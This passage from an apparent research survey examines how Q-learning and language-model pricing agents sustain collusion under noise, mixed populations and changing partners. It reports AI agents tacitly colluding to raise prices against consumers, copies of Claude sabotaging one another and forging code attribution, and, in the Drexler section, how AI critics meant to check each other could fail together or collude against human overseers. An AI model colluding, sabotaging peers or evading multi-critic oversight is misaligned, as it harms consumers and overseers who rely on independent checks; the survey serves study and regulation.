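Firms may also be able to see demand change. This removes the confusion but makes cheating more tempting in booms, because undercutting a rival pays most when customers are plentiful. Suppose payoffs double in a boom, to 28, 20 and 12, and half of all periods are booms. Cheating during a boom gains 8, while each later period of punishment costs 6 on average. The threshold for the discount factor therefore rises from 0.5 to 8/(8 + 6), or 0.57. Rotemberg and Saloner showed in 1986 that firms with discount factors below such a threshold can still collude if they lower their prices in booms, which reduces the temptation to cheat.

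Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested this with two Q-learning programs that sold identical goods. Before setting each price, the programs saw the current state of demand and each other's past prices. At a discount factor of 0.96, the most common outcome, in about half the sessions, was that both programs charged the same price in slumps and booms. That price averaged 2.66, while a monopolist would charge 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom, and it earned 81% of the monopoly profit. A program that cut its price by the smallest possible step gained in 17% of these sessions if it did so in a slump and in 31% if in a boom.

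Less patient programs, with discount factors of roughly 0.70 to 0.85, most often charged less in booms than in slumps, as the 1986 theory predicts. An investigator who saw prices fall during a boom might take this for fiercer competition, but the lower prices could be what sustains the collusion. The pattern appeared only when both programs could observe the state of demand. If only one could, the other responded to its low boom prices as it would to cheating, and the resulting price wars lowered prices in all conditions.

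With the same learning settings as Calvano and colleagues, the programs needed about 2.33 million periods to settle in the changing market, compared with 1.70 million when demand was always weak and 1.90 million when it was always strong. At one price change every five minutes, 2.33 million periods is about 22 years, and demand follows the same simple rule throughout. Ballestero (2021), in *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, found that Q-learning programs that set prices in turn still ended up pricing above the competitive level when their costs varied.

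### Two reasons to hold back in a noisy market

Financial markets are noisier than any of these. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning programs in a trading game like Tran and Yu's, in which traders who know an asset's value earn more together if they all order less. Other traders order at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders, so large orders by the informed traders push the price towards the asset's true value. Each program saw the previous period's price and asset value, but not its rivals' orders.

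The trading programs held back and earned more than they would have under competition across a wide range of conditions, but for two different reasons. One reason applied when there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset, which made the last price a good indicator of how aggressively everyone had traded. In these conditions, the programs traded cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. This works like Green and Porter's price wars, although no program had a model of its rivals. Each had learned that caution was more profitable after moderate movements, and its caution made further moderate movements likely.

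When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work. The programs still held back, because they had learned badly. Suppose that a large order earns 10 on average but anything from −20 to 40 in a single period, while a small order earns about 8 with little variation. A program that gives equal weight to its old estimate and its latest result values the large order at 10, loses 20, and lowers its estimate to −5. It then switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so its estimate stays too low. If it had gained 40 instead, its estimate would have risen to 25, but it would have kept placing large orders until ordinary results brought the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore leaves a lasting error. Each program gives up a strategy that would have served it well, but their profits rise because they all make the same mistake.

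Dou and colleagues call these two routes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Less random trading strengthens collusion that rests on threats and weakens collusion that rests on the learning error. More patience strengthens the first kind but hardly affects the second. Both kinds made prices reflect the assets' true value less well and made the market less liquid.

A regulator who made this market harder to interpret would therefore break up one kind of collusion and encourage the other. The second kind depends on how Q-learning responds to a chance run of low profits, so it may not occur in agents that learn differently or don't learn after deployment.

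### Whether anyone would wait for the learning

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that such learning takes too long to matter to a firm, and in the 2022 version they saw "no immediate reason for alarm". At a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for 0.6% of its value, so collusion that starts after 850,000 periods adds essentially nothing to the discounted profit the program is built to maximize.

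That version of the objection assumes that firms are implausibly impatient. A firm that changes prices every five minutes does not discount the next five minutes by 5%. At an interest rate of 5% a year, waiting eight years reduces the value of a profit by about a third. But the firm would still have to put up with largely random prices while it waited, and it could choose other software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) recounts the argument that choosing an algorithm is itself a move in the game. A sensible firm might not install a program that a rival can exploit while it learns.

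Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) show in *Beyond Human Intervention* that longer exploration can reduce a program's earnings, even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with only two actions per player. A program that explored briefly and did not settle on one outcome earned about 17% more over the first million rounds than one that explored for longer and learned to cooperate fully. They note that if the rounds were real prison sentences, a player would need many lifetimes to learn to cooperate.

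One reply is that better algorithms learn faster. Frick used soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method that experiments most where it is least certain. It maximises average profit, so Frick did not have to choose a discount factor for very short periods. In the same market that Calvano and colleagues used, it reached high prices within 50,000 periods. That is about six months if prices change every five minutes, or six years if they change hourly, which Frick considers more realistic.

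The results came faster but were weaker. The profit index averaged about 0.30, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. Even that share overstates the enforcement, because 41% of cuts were already unprofitable after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and undercutting could gain little. However, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so a firm would have had little reason to make them.

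Fast learning does not by itself lead to enforced collusion. PPO, one of the algorithms in the airline simulations, reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, but Frick found that it charged high prices whatever the rival did. Frick also cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on programs that use a model of demand to estimate what every price would have earned in each period. These programs learn much faster than ordinary Q-learning and typically end up at the competitive price.

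### Language models and noisy demand

Language models weaken the objection more than faster algorithms do, because the ones Fish and colleagues tested needed no training in the market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested whether noise disrupts such models. Two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model set prices for 300 rounds, with 20 runs per setting. The profit index was 0.44 without noise, and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.46 when each firm's demand varied at random by 15%, 35% and 50%. A second, time-dependent kind of noise gave values between 0.51 and 0.55. The paper concludes that noise, "if anything", makes collusion worse, but the margins of error are at least 0.14 on either side, too wide to show whether noise raised or lowered collusion.

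The noise also did not hide prices, because each agent's prompt still listed the competitor's exact price in every round. In the terms of the formula, a firm could detect every cheat and never had to accuse an honest rival. The experiment made the market less steady but kept prices visible, so it is closer to Ye's booms than to Green and Porter's cartel. These runs also included no forced deviation. If the model kept its prices high out of habit, as the small models that Tran and Yu audited often did, noisy demand gave it no reason to stop.

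### What one agent can see of another

Most of what a general-purpose agent does is invisible to the agents it deals with. Suppose each bookkeeping firm's agent can observe only whether its own firm loses a client in a given month. Clients leave for many reasons, so a firm loses one in 20% of months even when the rival isn't approaching them, and in 30% of months when it is. If the agents punish every lost client, the formula has a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, but with the payoffs above, b would have to be at least 0.45. The agents can't sustain the arrangement this way, however patient and capable they are. They could wait several months to see a pattern, but a cheat would profit in the meantime.

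Changing tasks also make it harder to judge whether a counterpart is behaving normally. In 2.33 million periods, Ye's programs saw only two states of demand, and both came back constantly. An agent that negotiates a lease on Monday and orders laptops on Tuesday has little history of either task to judge by. A low offer could be an attack or just the going rate for laptops. A capable language model's general knowledge of such deals should reduce false alarms, but the model can't use it to tell what this particular counterpart usually does.

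Some shared workplaces, however, are more transparent than most markets. A shared code repository normally records the author, time and exact lines of every change. Two coding agents that approve each other's work can see each rejection and the reason for it, and an agent that wanted to retaliate would know whom to punish. Here b is close to 1 and a is close to 0, so tacit enforcement is easier than in a market with noisy demand. Public price lists, like the one in Anthropic's pricing game, have a similar effect.

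A record helps only if it is accurate and agents read it. Agents that overlook messages, as Paliskara and colleagues' meal planners often did, will overlook breaches too. A forged entry, like the malicious code that Anthropic's agents passed off as another agent's, is worse for a cartel than a missing one, because the cartel then punishes someone else instead of the cheat.

Making one kind of action visible can also push cheating into another. When agents can take many kinds of action, b differs from one to the next, and an agent that cheats will choose the action with the lowest b. In Opus 4.6's vending cartel, for example, members could check a price but could not easily recognise a bad tip about suppliers.

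Developers can decide who sees the records. An agent's principal needs detailed logs to check the agent's work, but the agents on the other side of an interaction usually don't. Anonymous code review, for example, doesn't have to weaken oversight if the company keeps the names in a log that only people can read.

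## Identical rivals and mixed populations of agents

An agent that can see its rival's moves still has to interpret them, which is easier when the rival makes decisions the same way. In the main experiments of Calvano and colleagues and of Fish and colleagues, each program competed against an identical one. Carissimo and colleagues point out that most studies of pricing algorithms give all rivals the same settings, and they consider this highly unrealistic.

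Similarity helps firms collude first through patience, because each firm must be patient enough individually. With the earlier payoffs, where the threshold is 0.5, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 can't hold the monopoly price with a partner whose discount factor is 0.2. A lower collusive price requires less patience from both firms. In the logit market of the 2020 experiments, the threshold falls from about 0.40 at the monopoly price to about 0.10 at a price of 1.60, so two unequally patient firms may settle for whatever price the less patient one can sustain.

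Two identical agents also tend to start from the same price and respond to a change in the same way, so neither has to infer the other's usual behavior. But in the simulations by Carissimo and colleagues, the most profitable pairs of Q-learning programs combined one that learned fast, experimented often and gave future profits a lot of weight with one that learned slowly, experimented rarely and gave them little weight. The second program earned more. Two firms would have to tune their programs jointly to get such a pair.

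### Patience, data and size

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues varied one difference between agents at a time. Most of their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and sold in the usual logit market. Each prompt included the production cost, a discount factor, the agent's last plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. A run ended once all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Running each condition ten times took more than 2,200 hours of computing.

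Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one reached 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

The researchers' model predicts that a wholly impatient seller will not sustain any collusive price, so it does not explain the 10%. In the run they describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. Against a rival at 1.65, the most profitable price for the current round is about 1.55, and 1.60 earns within 1% of that profit. The impatient agent was therefore nearly following its instructions, and prices stayed up because the patient agent didn't match the lower price. By the demand formula, the patient agent earned about 0.264 per round and the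 impatient one 0.298, both more than the 0.223 they would have earned by competing. The 10% is about halfway between the results for the two matched pairs, so one impatient seller lowered prices without making them collapse.

When one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other saw only its own results, prices averaged 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. In the researchers' model, the patience a seller needs depends on ρ, the chance that its rival notices a price cut:

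δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

With the earlier payoffs, the threshold is 1/(1 + ρ), so it rises from 0.5 when the rival always notices to 0.67 when it notices half the time, and to 1 when it never does. The well-informed seller has more to gain from cheating because its partner can't see it cheat. This fits the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, in which the uninformed agent held its price at 1.60 and did not respond when the other tried 1.65. The informed agent then undercut it and settled at 1.55. However, they didn't test two uninformed agents together, so they can't separate the effect of unequal information from that of less information.

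They repeated these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each, and the ranking by price partly held. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, the pair with mixed patience 36% more, and the pair with unequal data 42% more. Two impatient agents charged 29% less than the competitive price. That is close to cost, although a seller that cares only about current profit should charge 1.47.

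Keppo and colleagues read the smaller price increases as weaker collusion, and customers did pay less. But the two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged 2.31, their profit index would be only about 0.14, compared with about 0.96 at the mixed pair's average price of 2.00. The difference in patience brought prices down to nearly the level a cartel would choose.

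Pairing a patient language model with a Q-learning program reduced the increase to 2% if the program had stopped learning and to 8% if it continued. Prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and both figures use the lower of the two final prices. The researchers attribute the result to Q-learning's inability to interpret a price rise as an invitation. But each Q-learning program had trained against another one before it faced an unfamiliar opponent. When Calvano and colleagues swapped partners among programs of a single type, profits also collapsed and took much longer than 1,000 rounds to recover. The mixed pairing therefore shows that these two kinds of program don't coordinate quickly, but it doesn't rule out coordination over a longer period.

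A difference in model size hardly affected the final price. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached 1.78, or 21% above the competitive price, although they took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two large models. In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and then settled between 1.80 and 1.85. The larger model then cut its price to 1.75, which won it more sales without starting a price war. Both models belonged to the Qwen family and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they were closely related despite their difference in size.

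### Adding sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents, and report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, respectively. They measured all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table corrects for this using the demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Competitive price for that number | Increase above it | Monopoly price |
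|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though a language model might also choose 2.00 just because it is a round number. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, as it does among people, and the five-seller markets never settled. But five sellers still charged noticeably more than competitors would. Their 1.51 is an average of the lowest final prices, so the typical price was probably higher.

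### Models from different companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied sellers that run on models from different companies. The four models were small, cheap versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, all with reasoning set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers and used the same demand formula. Lee tested every single-model market, every even split between two models, and one market with all four, running each 20 times. Keppo and colleagues stopped their runs early, but Lee ran all 200 rounds because a pilot had shown that stopping when prices looked stable would miss late changes, more often for some models than for others.

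Even when each model faced only its own copies, the profit index varied widely, from 0.79 for Claude and 0.72 for Gemini to 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because of overpricing, not competition. Its prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and drove customers away.

If mixing averaged these tendencies, a market of two different models would score midway between the two one-model markets. The table compares that midpoint with the mixed market's actual score.

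| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the one-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the one-model markets, a gap that chance could easily explain. Most of the individual comparisons are also too noisy to rely on alone. The clearest comparison is for the market with all four models, where half the runs ended near the competitive price and customers kept most of the benefit they would have had under competition.

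The pattern in the table comes from the opening rounds. Every Gemini seller in every run started at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Because Gemini's prices started higher and stopped falling at a higher level, markets that included it tended to settle at higher prices. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%, so these high prices look more like the unenforced ones that Tran and Yu found than like a cartel's.

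Identical habits could also hurt the sellers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed permanently at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Consumers in the all-Gemini markets were worse off on average than under a cartel.

In the mixed markets, the model that kept prices high was usually not the most profitable. Gemini charged about 1.85 when paired with DeepSeek, which charged 1.79. This six-cent difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. The gap lasted because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. Lee compares this to older theories of price leadership, in which one firm keeps the price high and the others sell more by charging slightly less. A regulator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore find one that never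 raised its price.

Including GPT among the sellers usually kept prices from converging, even when it ran just one or two of the four. Prices converged in 102 of 120 runs without GPT but in only 11 of 100 runs with it.

These rankings apply to particular cheap models in September 2026 and to one prompt, and Lee expects them to change. The more durable finding is that whether two models come from different vendors is a poor predictor of whether they compete. Lee cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which models chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

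### A person among the programs

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) analyzed mathematically what happens to a cartel of pricing programs when one seller goes back to setting prices by hand. They used the same kind of market as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in which the cheapest seller serves everyone and prices run from 0 to 1. The programs play an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the person follows a no-regret strategy, as the adaptive seller did in the earlier study.

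Suppose ten programs all charge 1 and share the sales, so that each earns 0.1 per round. If any of them ever charges less, the others will charge 0.1 forever. No program gains by undercutting the others, because after one good round it could never earn more than 0.1 per round. But a person who replaces one program experiments with lower prices, and the other programs drop their price to 0.1. The person then learns to charge just under 0.1 and takes every sale, so customers pay about a tenth of what they paid before.

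With cleverer threats, the programs can keep prices higher. The researchers constructed an equilibrium for N sellers in which the price after one person joins is about (1 + ln N)/N, or 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100. One person therefore does little to help customers when there are only two sellers. The researchers also proved that no equilibrium can keep the price higher by more than a constant factor if the person replaces a seller with at most the median profit. If M people join, the price can't exceed roughly M/e^(M−1), whatever the programs do, which is 0.74 for two people and 0.09 for five.

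The protection that a single person provides depends on the programs treating that person as another program. Collina and colleagues show that if the programs can recognise the person and choose new strategies in response, the price can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Language-model agents that read market histories might be able to do this, but a program with a fixed table could not. The theorems also describe what can happen in equilibrium, whereas real programs may not be in equilibrium and real people may not behave like no-regret learners.

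The laboratory evidence that Collina and colleagues summarise is mixed. In two experiments with human sellers, prices rose as more sellers let software set their prices. In a third, prices were sometimes lower in markets with both people and software than in all-human markets, because people and programs had trouble coordinating.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. The researchers had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station priced, and found that most occurred around the time the software arrived. Stations that expected to gain might have adopted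 first, so the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

Margins rose only at stations with local competition. If the software had just been better at finding the right price, stations without rivals should have gained too. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The published abstract gives no figure for the increase, but in a 2020 working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that margins did not change when one of two stations adopted it, but rose 28% when both did.

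Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion may require similar algorithms. The data don't show that, because in a market with one adopter the software competes with a person or an older routine rather than a different kind of software, and two adopters may have bought different products. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, note that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. Prices alone don't show which program a station ran or whether it would have punished a rival for deviating, and nobody could test for punishment by making one station deviate in a copy of the market.

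At least two explanations besides learned punishment fit the results. In a shorter article, Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, discuss whether a software supplier could act as a hub for coordination among the firms that use it. They summarize the results cautiously, writing that adoption "may have softened competition".

The other explanation is speed. In the model in *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022), each seller chooses a rule that sets its price based on its rival's price, and can revise that rule only occasionally. If station A's rule is always to charge the low price, station B loses nothing by adopting a rule that copies A's price, since both still charge the low price. When A next revises its rule, it knows that B will match whatever it charges, so its best choice is the high price. With two possible prices and standard assumptions about profit, the monopoly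 price is the only lasting outcome.

In this model, the managers choose the rules, so neither program has to learn anything. Both stations need software that reacts at once, which would explain why one adopter is not enough. The two programs can be different.

### Thousands of agents on one model

Competing firms usually differ in costs, history and management, even if they buy similar software. General-purpose agents can be much more alike, because thousands of them can run on one model. 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same branch name, and all of Lee's Gemini sellers chose the same first price with no contact. If two companies happened to choose the same model, their agents could also make the same opening offer.

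Agents can make the same move and still have conflicting interests. When Anthropic told identical copies of Claude to rewrite one program in different languages, they sabotaged one another. By contrast, a small model that Tran and Yu had trained against a cheater punished price cuts when it played against a copy of itself, though nobody had taught it to run a cartel. Sharing a model makes it easier for agents to predict each other, and their instructions largely determine how they use that ability.

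Some proposals for AI safety rely on systems being different enough to check each other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that such checks need not fail between very capable systems, contrary to a common view that the systems will collude against people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which later restated the argument, lists conditions that help collusion: few actors, similar histories and objectives, free communication, repeated and visible decisions, common knowledge of all this, and collusion that works even if some refuse to join. The opposite conditions make collusion fragile, and Drexler thinks developers can easily arrange them and often have practical reasons to.

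For example, a company might ask several different systems to propose a security plan and others to look for flaws in it. Each answers once, remembers nothing of earlier cases, and sees only what its task requires. A deceptive plan then succeeds only if every critic lets it through. If each critic independently lets through 20% of deceptive plans, five critics would all let one through about once in 3,000 cases. Drexler concludes that people could rely on the combined answer without trusting any single system.

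The calculation holds only if the critics fail independently. If the five critics are copies of one model that fail on the same plans, they all fail together 20% of the time, and four of them add nothing. This can happen without collusion. Copies with different instructions, or with some randomness in their answers, would fall somewhere between independent and identical failure.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and often on the output of other models. The Qwen-based models in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, for example, were trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. Two products with different names may also run on the same underlying model. A shared supplier can also have an interest in the outcome. Carissimo and colleagues point out that online platforms increasingly supply their sellers with the platform's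 own pricing software, which gives the platform a reason to tune rival sellers' programs together.

Lee's results offer some support for this reply. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, but both started at a round number above the monopoly price and stopped reacting once prices had settled. Together they produced the most collusive market in the study. Shared training data might explain the resemblance, though Lee did not test this.

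This weakens the case for using different vendors more than Drexler's argument, which also calls for opposed objectives. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and gained when prices stayed high. A critic that earns credit for each flaw it finds gains by exposing a deceptive plan, whichever company trained it. Objectives matter more as systems become more capable, because capable systems with no reason to oppose each other might all see that keeping quiet benefits them, however differently they were built. Drexler's scheme therefore depends on whether training makes a critic pursue the objective it was given.

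An operator can test whether its critics make independent mistakes by planting flaws in a set of plans and recording which flaws each critic misses. If two critics each miss 20% of the flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of the flaws should get past both. If 15% get past both, the second critic is mostly making the same mistakes as the first, and replacing it with a model that misses more flaws overall but fewer of the same ones could make the pair safer.

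## One permanent rival and many changing partners

Drexler's critics each answer once and remember nothing of earlier cases, so no plan-writer can reward or punish them later. In the pricing experiments, the same sellers meet every period, so a seller that is undercut can punish the cheater later. Most general-purpose agents fall somewhere in between. A company's purchasing agent might deal with a few suppliers' agents every week and with hundreds of others once.

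### Meeting the cheater again

Suppose a matching service pairs n agents at random in every period, and each pair plays the earlier pricing game. Each agent earns 10 if both cooperate and 6 if both compete, and an agent that cheats while its partner cooperates earns 14. The discount factor is 0.95. An agent that has been cheated always competes with the agent that cheated it, but still cooperates with everyone else. No other agent learns about the cheating.

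Cheating the current partner gains 14 − 10 = 4 at once. In each later period, the cheat meets the same partner with probability 1/(n − 1), and that meeting pays 6 instead of 10. The expected loss per later period is therefore 4/(n − 1). All later periods together have a weight of 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19, so cooperation holds only if

4 ≤ 19 × 4/(n − 1), which means n − 1 ≤ 19.

Twenty agents can sustain cooperation this way, but 22 cannot. In a pool of 1,000, an agent that cheats once gains 4 and loses less than 0.1 as a result.

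The grim-trigger condition gives the same answer if the discount factor is the weight an agent puts on its next meeting with the same partner. With m possible partners, that weight is 19/(m + 19), which is 0.95 with one partner, 0.5 (exactly the threshold) with 19, about 0.16 with 99, and below 0.02 with 999. Collusion at a lower price can survive with more possible partners. In the logit market of the 2020 experiments, agents can sustain the monopoly price with up to about 28 possible partners and a price of 1.60 with up to about 170.

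More patience also raises the limit, to 99 partners at a discount factor of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. Software that makes a thousand deals a day hardly discounts the next one for the delay. That alone doesn't make collusion sustainable in large pools, because the discount factor also has to include the chance that the relationship ends. If operators shut down or replace one agent in 20 each period, the factor can't exceed 0.95, however quickly the agents trade.

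### When strangers punish

The calculation assumes that only the victim retaliates. Under community enforcement, third parties also punish cheaters, so a cheater can be punished without meeting its victim again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that this can sustain cooperation among agents who keep changing partners, in one example even when each agent knows only its own experience. The paper also proves that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with its conduct.

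Agents who know only their own experience can still punish a stranger who cheats. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, describes a scheme in which every agent cooperates until somebody cheats it, and from then on cheats everyone it meets. In a pool of 1,000, a single act of cheating leaves two agents who no longer cooperate, the cheat and its victim. They cause about two more to stop cooperating in the next period, and the number roughly doubles each time. On average, about 40% of the pool has stopped cooperating after eight periods and 98% after eleven. With the payoffs above, an agent that starts this and keeps cheating earns an extra 4 per period at first but later loses 4 per period for good, ending up about 18 worse off than if it had stayed honest. Under this scheme, the patience that agents need grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size.

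Under this scheme, one mistake ends cooperation throughout the community, and an agent that has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating, since defecting would speed up a collapse that hurts it too. Ellison showed in 1994 that milder versions avoid both problems. In one, a public random signal occasionally restarts cooperation for everyone, so cooperation survives if mistakes are rare enough.

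Wolitzky nevertheless considers these results too optimistic, because large populations probably contain some members who never follow the scheme. If each agent has a 1% chance of being a stubborn cheat, a pool of 1,000 has about ten on average, and the chance that it has none is about one in 23,000. The collapse would therefore almost certainly start in the first period.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that no cleverer scheme can sustain cooperation either if the pool is large, agents can't recognise each other, and some of them may be stubborn cheats. In a large pool, having eleven stubborn cheats is almost as likely as having ten, so if one ordinary agent copies them, the population behaves much as it might have done anyway. The others therefore can't make their conduct depend much on that one agent. The imitator is treated almost as well as an honest agent and keeps what it would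 have given up by cooperating. Every ordinary agent can reason this way, so nearly all of them cheat, however patient they are.

Recognising partners is of limited help in a large population. Each period, an agent learns only whether its current partner cooperated, so keeping track of 1,000 agents takes on the order of 1,000 periods. Punishment then comes too late to deter agents who don't care about what happens that far ahead. Publishing the latest moves of a few randomly chosen agents doesn't solve this, but gossip does, because partners who tell each other what they think of everyone else exchange more information as the population grows. Wolitzky concludes that cooperation in large groups probably requires punishing particular individuals, which requires extensive records and communication.

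Stubborn cheats would make collusion harder among software agents, and they are almost certain to exist, since it takes only one operator who instructs an agent always to undercut. But programs can share reputations with far less effort than villagers can, which could help colluders. A file with the standing of a million agents is small, and two agents could exchange it before every deal.

### What a record has to show

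The content of the records matters as well as their size. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Cheating instead of cooperating therefore gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against another cheat.

Suppose an agent's record lists only its own past moves. Cooperating today then improves the agent's future by the same amount, v, whoever today's partner is. The agent will cooperate with an honest partner only if v is at least 2, and it will punish a dishonest partner by cheating only if v is at most 1. No value of v satisfies both conditions, so with these payoffs no arrangement in which agents strictly prefer to follow the rules can sustain cooperation.

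If the record also shows what the partner did in each meeting, a simple rule can sustain cooperation. A record stays good as long as every meeting ended with both sides cooperating or both cheating. Agents with good records cooperate with each other and cheat anyone whose record is bad. Exploiting a cooperator spoils an agent's record, but punishing a known cheat does not. Wolitzky also reports that records of only an agent's own actions can be enough if agents can refuse a deal. Refusing looks different from cheating, so nobody confuses a punisher with a cheat. Most commercial agents can already refuse deals.

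### Colluding programs meet a new rival

The theory covers agents who choose their strategies knowing how partners are matched. A learning program has to find its strategy by experience, and the pricing programs each learned with one partner. Most of their collusive profit disappeared when Calvano and colleagues swapped the partners. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) studies whether collusion survives such a change. It argues that a firm would train its software privately before using it, and so would meet rivals that had trained elsewhere.

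They used the same logit market with 20 possible prices and production costs between 1 and 1.7. In training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87, and the programs took more than two million rounds on average to settle. The researchers then stopped the learning and paired programs from separate training sessions that differed only in their random numbers. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. When the new rival also had a different production cost from the old one, the index was on average 72% lower than in training. Most of the remaining profit went to the seller with the lower cost.

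Eschenbaum and colleagues traced where trained pairs of pricing programs would end up, starting from each of the 400 combinations of last-round prices. Some pairs returned to their high price from every starting point. Others had several resting points, so a disturbance could move them permanently to a different price. Two pairs that had settled on the same high price could also punish a price cut in very different ways, because each program had learned replies that worked with its own partner's replies. When the researchers matched one program from each of two such pairs, the new pair had several resting points, none of them the old high price.

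Coordination did survive a change of partner when the researchers hid the rival's price, leaving each program to base its choice only on its own last price. This cut the number of situations a program could face from 400 to 20, too few for it to adapt closely to one rival. Results against unfamiliar rivals were then almost identical to those in training, although the index was high only in the markets with higher costs. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their software.

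The prices that carried over can't have been enforced, though. Once learning has stopped, a program that sees only its own last price follows the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so a rival could undercut it without being punished. The programs that could punish undercutting lost their coordination when they faced unfamiliar rivals.

A firm might also let its software keep learning in the market. When Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed this, the programs that could see both prices recovered a fairly high index, but so slowly that the researchers doubt any firm would wait. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) are less dismissive in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in 500 pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they held up against an opponent designed to exploit them. Each firm then chose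 a type of program and a learning rate, and its program played against one from a different pair for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for combinations of choices that neither firm would want to change.

When both firms had a cost of 1, those combinations produced a profit index of about 0.5 to 0.7. In one of them, both firms chose programs that colluded readily but were easy to exploit, and set them to learn fast. Programs that had trained together scored over 0.8 with little or no further learning. So programs that have not trained together can reach high prices within months, and firms acting in their own interest may still choose such programs.

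The result depends on favourable conditions. Luo and colleagues had rescaled the programs' tables so that their highest estimates matched the profits of full collusion. When firms could also choose lower starting estimates, they chose them and colluded less. Collusion also weakened when the market ran for only 3,000 rounds, and it disappeared when one firm's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1. Calvano and colleagues had reported an index of about 0.76 with costs even further apart, but their programs had the same settings and had learned together.

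Language models carried habits from one partner to the next more easily. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini set one of four prices for 50 rounds. With no history and no advice on strategy, it charged the competitive price unless the session happened to start at high prices. They gave some agents a record of earlier play against a tit-for-tat opponent or a robustly colluding Q-learning program. Two kinds of agent prepared this way came close to full collusion with each other, despite never having played each other before. One kind could also raise prices again after long competition by repeatedly trying high prices until some of its opponents followed.

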